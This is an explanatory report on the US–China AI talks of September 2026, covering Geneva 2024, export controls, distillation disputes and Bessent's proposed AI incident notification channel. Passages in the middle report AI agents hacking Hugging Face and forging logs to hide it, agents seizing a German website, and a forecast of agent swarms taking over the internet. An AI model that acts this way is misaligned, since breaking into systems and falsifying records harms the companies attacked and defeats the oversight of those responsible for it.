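# The US–China AI talks of September 2026 and their outcome

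## How the talks came to be planned, May 2024 to July 2026

The United States and China held official talks on artificial intelligence (AI) in New York on 20 September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, told reporters afterwards that the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). A few days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents.

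The US and China are the world's two leading AI powers and rivals in trade and military affairs. Since late 2023, officials on both sides have looked, on and off, for a way to discuss the dangers of AI without first settling that rivalry. They met once for that purpose in 2024, then dropped the effort for two years.

### Frontier models, export controls and risks that cross borders

The talks mainly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In the spring of 2026 these included two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both had already found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. This ability can help criminals exploit flaws as well as help engineers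 repair them.

A developer's control over such a model depends on how it releases the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model behaves, and can filter requests, refuse customers or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, modify and run the model. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution analysis by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), explains that safeguards on open-weight models are hard to preserve because users can modify the models without the developer's knowledge. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, while Anthropic's Mythos is closed-weight.

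The biggest source of friction between the two governments is US export controls, which limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Developers need large numbers of these chips to train frontier models, so the controls affect how quickly Chinese companies can catch up. At a press briefing in November 2024, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, defended the policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a very small fraction of trade for reasons of national security. He also said that Chinese officials at all levels objected to the controls, in public and in private (White House, 2024). In June 2026 the Trump administration went further and used an export control order to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and its more heavily safeguarded version, Fable.

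Singer argues that rivals should discuss AI safety because anyone can misuse a model anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. A criminal group could attack American banks with a Chinese model, or Chinese banks with an American one, and neither government could prevent this by regulating its own companies. In a May 2026 essay, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Xiao thought a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and preferred narrow measures, including communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarised that essay and one by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai. Cai also called for incident reporting and early warning, but added that China would not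 accept risk assessments "defined unilaterally by the US." Chinese scholars had therefore published the idea of an incident channel four months before Bessent proposed a notification mechanism in New York.

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California, that experts from their governments should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two officials led the US delegation: Tarun Chhabra, who directed technology and national security policy at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator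 and the foreign affairs office of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

The two governments issued no joint statement. Each published a readout, its own summary of the meeting, and both were polite about the tone. Adrienne Watson, a spokesperson for the US National Security Council, called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the US had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (White House, 2024). She did not specify the misuse, as Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*. The Chinese foreign ministry said in its readout, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, that China had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure in AI. China also wanted the United Nations to lead global AI governance, which Keaten and Chan read as a move that could sideline the US. The readouts record almost no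 common ground beyond a recognition that AI brings both opportunities and risks.

A second round once seemed likely but never took place. In August 2024 Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, in Beijing. According to the Chinese press release, which Geopolitechs translated in *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, they agreed to arrange another AI meeting, among other things.

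Analysts mostly blame the composition of the delegations. In Singer's account the Americans brought technical experts to talk about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts whose interest was in lifting export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander tell much the same story and conclude that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The lists of participants bear this out only in part. China had sent people from its technical ministries, and Chhabra and Center were themselves policy officials. The clearer difference lay in who was in charge: a diplomat responsible for relations with America on one side, technology and security officials on the other. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* draws from this that Beijing saw the dialogue as one more support for the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, whereas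 Washington saw a specialised channel for managing risk. (MacCarthy and Schonander also describe Geneva as a meeting about military AI. Neither readout mentions military uses.)

The mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, since both governments still wanted another round three months later. Time was also short, as Biden had less than five months left in office when Sullivan and Wang met. According to Geopolitechs, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the US government was lukewarm about a safety dialogue and bargained with China mainly over chips and computing power. A week after Geneva, analysts at RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had already warned that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the broader state of US–China relations.

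### The statement on nuclear weapons, and what "first" means

The best-known result of this period came from a meeting between Biden and Xi in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the readout from the White House (2024), they agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the point. Sullivan said that the two countries had never made such a statement before. When a reporter asked what had changed since China refused, only months earlier, to sign a similar text from a conference in Seoul, Sullivan left the question to Beijing.

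The statement committed neither side to much. Sullivan did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to an AI system. The longer-term worry was that two nuclear powers with strong AI industries could not agree on "basically anything" in the field. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but neither made its own restraint depend on the other's, so there was no bargain that either could break. They regard this as a good model for later understandings on AI because it requires little trust. It also gives each side little means of checking the other. When reporters asked Sullivan whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would carry the agreement forward, he said, "No, obviously not."

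The Geneva meeting was official and dealt with AI risk and safety, and the Chinese foreign ministry called it the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue. The label often given to the 2026 talks, "the first official AI safety talks" between the two countries, is therefore wrong without a qualifier. Reuters reports popularized the label but made narrower claims. Chen (2026), *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, describes the planned talks as the first official US–China dialogue on AI under Trump, and mentions Geneva in the sentence before. A later Reuters report, which ran as GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*, calls them the first talks "devoted exclusively to AI" since Trump took office for a second time. That description fits the plan better than the event, because Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng also discussed trade in New York.

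### Mythos and the role of the Treasury

Interest in a dialogue revived in April 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released to the public. It gave access instead to selected organisations, so that they could strengthen their systems before attackers acquired similar tools. The programme, Project Glasswing, grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a request for access from a Chinese think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for the talks. It gave the US reason to worry about who might obtain such a model, and China reason to worry about a model that only American companies and their partners could use.

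Chinese attitudes had been changing before that. Singer points to the Shanghai AI Lab, which had built its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the lab's results as similar to Anthropic's. Singer says that in 2024 only the Americans had come to talk about extreme risks.

The State Department and the White House had led for the US in Geneva, but the Treasury later took over AI diplomacy, largely because of warnings from banks. Early in 2026, financial institutions warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure open to attack, including the payment systems of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, according to people familiar with the discussions cited in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion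 in the first quarter of the year. Private alternatives could not handle all of that traffic if Fedwire failed.

In April, Bessent met the chair of the Federal Reserve and the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos, and the Treasury then worked with the 11 largest banks to fix weaknesses in their software. Bessent also pushed into general AI policy. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) describes his "outsize role" in drafting an executive order on advanced models and his quarrel with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom he thought too slow to protect infrastructure and the financial system. Trump eventually signed an order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models and gave the Treasury a new clearinghouse for cyber threats. By late June, Bessent was calling himself "one of the point people on our AI policy".

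The two governments also already had a channel for talks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the May 2025 trade deal named Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, as the American negotiators opposite He Lifeng. Bessent and He met again in South Korea in May 2026 to prepare for Trump's visit to Beijing, according to Daily Sabah's *Top US, Chinese officials hold talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*. Adding AI to this channel was probably easier than building a new one, although the reporting on Bessent's rise in AI policy emphasizes the banks rather than his talks with He.

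Singer wanted the US to reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would loosen export controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted export controls kept out of the AI talks altogether. Keeping the issues separate is harder when the same two people negotiate over tariffs, minerals and AI. But decisions on chip sales belonged to a different department, Commerce, as Bessent pointed out in May.

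### What the Beijing summit produced

On 6 May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that both governments were considering putting AI on the agenda for the coming summit. Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed that Bessent was already leading the American side of the proposed discussions and that Beijing had not yet chosen a counterpart. On 10 May US officials confirmed to Hunnicutt and Bose (2026) that Trump and Xi would discuss AI, along with Iran, Taiwan and nuclear weapons.

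Bessent gave the fullest account of what the Americans wanted. In an interview aired by CNBC on 14 May, the first day of the summit, Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, such as hackers, criminals and terrorists. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, also reported Bessent's view that China was willing to talk because the US was ahead. Bessent doubted that there would be any discussions if China were leading, and described a plan to write "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the rules and then take them to the rest of the world. This is hard to reconcile with Cai Cuihong's condition, published the same day, that China would not let itself be folded into American frameworks.

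Open-weight models were a more practical difficulty. A protocol against non-state actors can work for closed-weight models, whose developers decide who may use them, but it can do little about models that anyone may download. Chinese developers release most of their models that way. MacCarthy and Schonander advised the US not to press China on open-weight models, since China would see this as an attempt to hold back its AI industry by other means. The Trump administration was also poorly placed to do so, having praised open models for their "geostrategic value" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

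Trump was vaguer than Bessent. On the flight home on 15 May, Trump told reporters that the two leaders had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). Asked which guardrails, he answered, "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." When a reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he said, "Could be, yeah." He first said that Nvidia's H200 chips, which the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy, had not come up, then said that they had. In an interview with Fox News he sounded doubtful about the idea of guardrails, saying it was "a little hard" to put them on while competing, though he still wanted some. The two leaders signed nothing on AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*.

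The clearest official confirmation came from Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, who told a press conference on 19 May that Trump and Xi had discussed AI constructively and had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue" on it. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026), contains nothing about non-state actors, a protocol, a date or an agenda. Guo spoke of promoting AI development as well as governing AI, a broader subject than the one Bessent had described.

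The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May on the results of the summit does not mention AI. It covers aircraft, soybeans, beef, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, and presents two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, as the cornerstone of the agreement. Yet according to AI Safety China, Bessent counted the coming talks on AI protocols among the three most important achievements of the meeting, alongside trade and investment. Bessent and the Chinese foreign ministry both reported an agreement to hold the talks, but the omission suggests that the White House was not yet ready to put the dialogue in writing. The two governments had published no common description of what they had agreed to discuss.

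Reactions in the US Senate did not follow party lines. Semafor reported that James Lankford, a Republican, favoured talks and that Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but waiting for details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected it to use the channel to steal intellectual property. Singer, who supported the talks but took that risk seriously, suggested that the two sides could compare how they organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialist biological knowledge that goes into a model.

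### The plan of July 2026

Bessent had said in May that meetings could begin "within the next four to eight weeks". That period was nearly over when Chen reported on 21 July, citing five people familiar with the matter, that the two governments would hold AI talks in September. They would probably meet before Xi's visit to the US, planned for 24 September. Four of the sources said that Bessent would lead for the US. The dates, location, agenda and other participants were still undecided. None of the ministries and agencies that Chen contacted in Washington and Beijing had replied by publication.

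Expectations for the talks were low. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem and expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model". Analysts told Chen that Beijing wanted to discuss Mythos, how the US would control the release of later frontier models, and possible American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which Washington was considering for US companies. Chinese authorities were weighing limits on foreign access to China's own most powerful models, only days after Xi had presented the country as the champion of open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai (Quartz, 2026). Such limits would come closer to achieving Bessent's aim of keeping strong models out of the wrong hands than any protocol then under discussion.

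On the day Chen's report appeared, Treasury Secretary Bessent told Fox Business that the US could impose sanctions if it found that foreign developers had stolen from American models. According to MeriTalk, he said investigators were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones.

A source told Chen that China wanted real engagement and technical discussions from the US "rather than political talks". By most accounts, the roles had been reversed in Geneva in 2024, when the Americans came for a technical conversation and the Chinese raised political issues. This time the US had chosen a finance minister to lead, and Chinese authorities expected to spend another month deciding which officials to send and from which ministries. A week before Chen's report, MacCarthy and Schonander had reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee,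 the Communist Party's highest body. Someone of that rank would bring authority, but in Triolo's view it would help only if both sides also sent people with real expertise in AI, cyber security and intelligence.

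## What each side wanted before the meeting, late July to 19 September 2026

### The call of 30 July

Nine days after Chen reported the plan for September talks, Bessent and Greer held a video call with He Lifeng to prepare for Xi's visit. The call was cordial and lasted more than an hour, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*. Bessent's statement afterwards covered the new boards for trade and investment and China's promises on rare earths and American farm goods, but did not mention AI. The passages of the Chinese readout in TTNews' *U.S.-China call lays groundwork for upcoming Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) do not mention AI either. In them, He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" over recent US measures, and both sides agreed to "enhance communication, build mutual trust and dispel doubt".

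AI may still have come up on 30 July, though neither government said so publicly. TTNews lists the new Chinese open-weight models among the causes of friction at the time, along with fresh tariffs, rare earths and possible Chinese arms shipments to Iran. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese officials repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks in preparatory meetings with the Americans and saw them as a major result of the coming summit.

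### What Washington wanted to discuss

The American aims became public in early September, mostly through anonymous sources. On 4 September Chen reported that the US wanted the two countries to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. It had suggested asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and to share information that could prevent such attacks. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, was sounding out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals. The US also wanted to discuss the prospect of a Chinese model as good at cyberattacks as Mythos, and the alleged Chinese copying of American models.

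Nikkei Asia reported two days later that AI-directed cyberattacks would also top the American list at the 24 September summit. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) repeats that report and links the subject to a series of incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of control. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, an AI startup, and forged logs to hide what they had done. In the spring, another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents.

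These incidents broadened the problem that Bessent had described in May. A protocol against non-state actors would not help much against an agent that starts an attack without anyone's instructions. A laboratory would need to notice such an attack quickly and warn the companies at risk, some of which might be in the other country. The proposal that laboratories police themselves suited an administration that disliked regulation, but it left open what would happen if a laboratory missed an attack or chose not to report it.

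American officials were slow to confirm any of this. A White House official told Reuters that there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September", as Stan notes, and a Treasury spokesperson told Chen that the two sides "may meet in October". On 16 September Bessent gave a statement to Curi and Caputo (2026) for *Scoop*, an Axios report on the talks planned for that weekend. He said that the US remained the leader in AI and was open to discussions on "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems". The discussions would cover both open-weight and closed-weight models. People familiar with the plans told Curi and Caputo that the meetings would last several hours, with a flexible agenda that also included trade, rare earths and other economic issues.

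Bessent did not list the shared risks or explain what he meant by "bifurcation". The word most naturally means a split into two separate technical systems, each with its own models, standards and safety practices. It is odd for the US to want to avoid such a split while withholding advanced chips from China, since the controls give China a strong reason to build a separate system. Perhaps Bessent meant only that the two countries should have common safety rules, which would fit the plan he had described in May.

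The reference to open-weight models was more concrete. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that the US government reviews only closed models under the executive order of June 2026. The Chinese open models that worried Washington therefore fell outside its main safety measure, and talks with Beijing were one of the few ways to bring them under any safeguards. But the day before the Axios statement, Bessent had told Congress that America needed more open models to compete with China, according to Revell (2026), *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*.

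The rivalry also limited how much the US could offer. Bessent had said in June that the "biggest risk" for America on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). A government that believes this will hesitate to share anything that might make Chinese models better, including safety methods. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes weighing a technique's effect on safety against its effect on capability. If it makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Carnegie argues, the US should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. These percentages would be hard to estimate before sharing the technique, however. Carnegie adds that Chinese researchers might well make the next advances in safety testing, in which case the US would gain from an exchange too.

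### What Beijing wanted to discuss

China published no agenda. Its wishes have to be pieced together from the same anonymous reports and from its ministries' replies to American moves. According to the Nikkei account that Stan relays, Beijing wanted to use the summit to reopen the question of export controls on high-end chips. (The New York talks left these controls aside, as Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports.)

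The fullest official statement of the Chinese case came on 9 September, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce accused the US of seeking a "monopoly on computing power" and of trying to keep for a few companies what should be open to every country on fair terms. The ministry still offered "constructive and professional discussions" based on equality and mutual benefit, and noted that the two presidents had already agreed to a dialogue. It then threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese AI companies. Beijing evidently wanted the talks, but did not want the US to use them to make demands.

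American supporters of the controls saw them as the way to get China to negotiate seriously. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that only "maximum pressure" through export controls, alongside a narrow dialogue, can change its calculation. This argument gives the US a reason to refuse the concession China most wanted. McGuire also assumes that pressure makes China more willing to cooperate on safety, but the Commerce Ministry's statement suggests that it could equally make China retaliate.

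China had safety concerns of its own. Singer told Chen that the Chinese side doubted whether the US regulated its most advanced models sufficiently. The doubt had some basis, because Chinese developers must submit their models to the internet regulator for security tests before releasing them to the public, while the American reviews were voluntary and the government had not published its criteria. But China's tests are somewhat less of a safeguard than this suggests, because they concern content, and a model could pass them and still be very good at hacking banks. Domino Theory describes Chinese AI rules as mostly concerned with fraud, manipulation, vulnerable groups and the moral and social effects of what models produce.

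By early September Chinese authorities were also publicly warning of more extreme dangers. The internet regulator warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks", and the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks. A blog affiliated with state media argued that any limits on frontier models should apply equally to Chinese and American ones. Given the official warnings, the Foreign Ministry's later complaint about "fear-mongering" was probably not a denial that AI is dangerous.

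### The dispute over slowing AI down

That complaint was a response to events in America. On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay calling on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories had already called for "pacing the frontier". Curi and Caputo report that AI chief executives had also been asking for US–China coordination on safety standards.

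Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. The attack on Hugging Face gives this worry some support, since it showed that agents could already break into a company and cover their tracks. But taking over the internet would be much harder, and the attack is little evidence of when agents could do it. The case for slowing down does not depend on that forecast, because if developers cannot reliably control the agents they have, they have reason to fix this before they build stronger ones.

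Amodei wrote that a global slowdown "will require cooperation with China" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). But he also warned that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the US and the world. He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres in other countries (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chip limits could still support a slowdown, because they would lengthen the American lead, and a country can safely slow down only if its rival is not about to overtake it.

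Trump did not want to slow AI development. On 13 September he said the US was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he called the executives' appeals for regulation a "hoax" and said the country needed only a strong president, which it had "in spades", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

A better argument for Trump's position than the ones he gave starts from the premise that the dangers are real. If American laboratories paused and Chinese ones did not, the same dangerous abilities would appear a little later in Chinese models, and the US would have given up its lead. That lead was already short. Earlier in the year the Commerce Department had put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier. In August Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, said he would not be surprised if Chinese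 models began to dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. A six-month pause could use up most of an eight-month lead.

This is a good argument against pausing alone. It is much weaker against a pause that includes China, and Amodei said a global slowdown would need China's participation. The obvious way to find out whether China would join was to ask, and the administration was due to meet a Chinese vice premier within days. By rejecting a slowdown outright before the talks began, it gave up the chance to ask.

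Beijing objected too. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that everyone should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". Xinhua presents this as a reply to the executives who wanted to slow the technology down, while Castillo and Chan present it as a reply to Amodei's call to curb China. Guo's wording fits either reading, and Amodei had called for both a slowdown and curbs on China in the same essay.

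The Chinese case is strongest against that combination. China would have to stop trying to catch up, while American companies would keep the best models and the best chips for building the next ones. Amodei had been open about wanting the US to stay ahead. Beijing could easily see the plan as an attempt to freeze the American lead in the name of safety, and the state-run Global Times dismissed the essay within a day. It is unknown whether China would have accepted an equal slowdown with the chip controls lifted. Guo did not say, and the US showed no interest in offering one.

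### Accusations of copying, and China's reply

The most public quarrel before the meeting concerned distillation, the practice of training an AI model on the output of a stronger one. It lets a developer obtain some of the stronger model's abilities for much less than it would cost to develop them from scratch. American officials had accused Chinese companies of this in April, before Trump went to Beijing. They did so again after Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to help create it. (Chen dates Kratsios's accusation to June, which is probably a mistake, given the release date in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.)

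On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the charge in more detail in a joint advisory, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The companies had allegedly sent requests through many routes to get around access rules, and had bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop.

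That same day Bessent told an audience in Dallas that because the Chinese "distill our models", they "can never get ahead of us", according to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. His argument holds for a company that only copies, but a company can also copy to catch up cheaply and then do its own research. Bessent himself treated this as possible in June, when he warned that China might get ahead.

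China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a normal and neutral method that developers use everywhere, and pointed out that American companies had themselves reported distilling Chinese models. Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reported that the ministry had made the same countercharge in July. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

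CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noticed a tension in the July statement, in which the Commerce Ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that everyone did it. The charge of double standards leaves out that Chinese developers give their open-weight models away, whereas American developers of closed models sell access on terms that, according to the US agencies, the Chinese companies broke. The ministry replied that some of those terms, such as broad geographical restrictions, were unfair.

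All this made the American proposal on cyberattacks harder to carry out. The US was asking laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, but several of China's leading laboratories were companies that US agencies had just accused of systematic theft. An American company that warned of an attack on its systems might also reveal to a competitor how those systems worked.

Earlier talks had also left suspicions. An analyst in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that Beijing had used the Biden-era meetings mainly to gather information about the United States, and had often sent foreign ministry officials with little technical expertise. The complaint about expertise is only partly fair to the Geneva delegation. The charge of gathering information is hard to test, because learning about the other side is also a major purpose of a safety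 dialogue.

### Where the two agendas met

The table below lists each side's positions just before the meeting. They are based on public statements and anonymous reports, because neither government had published an agenda.

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed cyberattacks and rogue agents | Top priority; wanted laboratories to share information | Warned publicly about loss of control; wanted to be able to manage a crisis |
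| Open-weight models | Wanted the talks to cover them | Promoted them as a benefit to all countries |
| Copying of American models | Wanted to raise it | Denied wrongdoing and threatened countermeasures |
| Chip export controls | Kept them in force | Wanted to reopen the question |
| American rules for frontier models | Trump opposed new federal rules | Doubted that existing rules were sufficient |
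| Slowing development | Refused | Objected to the American proposal |

The clearest overlap was in the first row. Singer told Chen that both sides wanted to be sure they could "manage a cross-border crisis effectively". Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, expected limited results but thought a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring AI safety incidents would be an important start. Neither side would need to give way on chips or copying before setting up such a channel.

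In early September both countries signed the Carolina Principles at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where Kratsios also met China's science minister, Yin Hejun. The principles discourage governments from writing laws specifically for AI. China already had several such laws and rules, so it probably signed more to keep the mood friendly than to reflect its policy.

Military AI was missing from both reported lists. Security experts from the two countries were proposing red lines around nuclear systems, human control over the most serious cyberattacks, and a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI. The Straits Times describes their concern that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the affected government might have only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked it. A finance minister and a vice premier who usually negotiated over trade were not the obvious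 people to settle these military questions.

Even on incidents, the two sides had different ideas of who should talk to whom. The American proposal that Chen described relied on laboratories, while Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, looked primarily to governments. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), published four days after the New York meeting, Sun suggested that each country identify the departments responsible, and that the two countries agree on which incidents require notification and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts.

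## The New York meeting of 20 September 2026: who attended and what was said

### A Sunday at JPMorgan's headquarters

Bessent and He Lifeng met on Sunday 20 September in Manhattan, at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank. JPMorgan agreed to lend its building because the United Nations General Assembly was about to bring heavy security to midtown. The bank took no part in the talks, a person familiar with the planning told Reuters, whose report appeared in AsiaOne as *US Treasury's Bessent, China's He to meet on Sunday at JPMorgan headquarters* (2026). Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was invited to the White House dinner for Xi later that week, as were other American executives.

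The talks were due to start at 10.30 in the morning. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet with a reporter on the spot, timed Bessent's briefing to journalists after the talks at 7.52 in the evening, a little over nine hours after the scheduled start (*贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑*, 2026). The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix reported that the talks lasted about eight hours (*中美经贸磋商，为元首会晤“暖场”*, 2026), which fits if the day included breaks or started late.

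It is less certain that the teams met again on Monday. A source told the news agency AFP on Sunday that working-level meetings "could continue" into the next day, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Stanciuc wrote on Monday that they had continued, but The Next Web published that article at 9.48 am GMT, or 5.48 am in New York, so Stanciuc was probably restating the plan as a fact. A Monday session is still likely, since the two sides had only until Thursday to prepare the summit.

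AFP's source said the talks would focus on AI, trade, rare earths and other topics. A trade truce reached in Busan, South Korea, the previous autumn had capped US tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20 percent and would expire on 10 November, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths would end the same day. American officials also wanted a steady supply of rare-earth magnets for US manufacturers. AFP thought the talks might also cover China's promised purchases of farm goods and its oil trade with Iran, with which the US had been at war for more than six months. No published account gives the share of the day spent on AI.

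### The delegations

Press reports name Bessent and Greer as the US participants, and He Lifeng and Li Chenggang, China's international trade negotiator, as the Chinese participants. Neither the readouts nor the press reports mention an official from either side responsible for AI, science, cyber security or foreign affairs.

The known members of the Chinese team were the people who already negotiated with Bessent and Greer over tariffs. This was a clear change from Geneva in 2024, when China sent people from its technical ministries, and a surprise after the July reports that China wanted technical discussions.

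Unnamed specialists may have come along, since readouts usually name only the leaders of a delegation. Technical staff would do most of their talking in working-level meetings, about which almost nothing is public. Bessent had also spent months working on Mythos and the security of payment systems, but understanding why banks worry about a model does not mean he knew how to test one. On the public evidence, the New York meeting had the seniority but not the expertise that Triolo had called for in July, and China did not get the technical talks it wanted.

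The US could have sent someone closer to the technology, such as Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had met China's science minister in North Carolina earlier that month. His absence from the list of known participants suggests that the US did not plan a detailed discussion of models on 20 September. A proposal to exchange warnings did not yet require one, but deciding later which incidents deserve a warning would require one.

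### The notification mechanism as Bessent proposed it

Bessent announced the American proposal in the lobby of the bank, with Greer beside him. Under it, the US and China would notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. According to Stanciuc, Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty.

Bessent gave two reasons, Sedensky reported for the Associated Press. The US wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". It also thought the world's two leading AI powers should become more transparent to each other, as countries should in any cross-border activity. The second reason is stronger because it holds even if the two governments share few goals. Even while quarrelling about chips and copying, each would want to know whether an attack on its banks came from the other's military or from an AI agent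 that had escaped its developer's control.

The proposed notification mechanism would require less of China than the protocol against non-state actors that Bessent had described in May. It would not restrict open-weight models and would require only a message when something went wrong. Bessent may have spoken of common goals out of politeness just before a state visit, but his language fit the more modest request.

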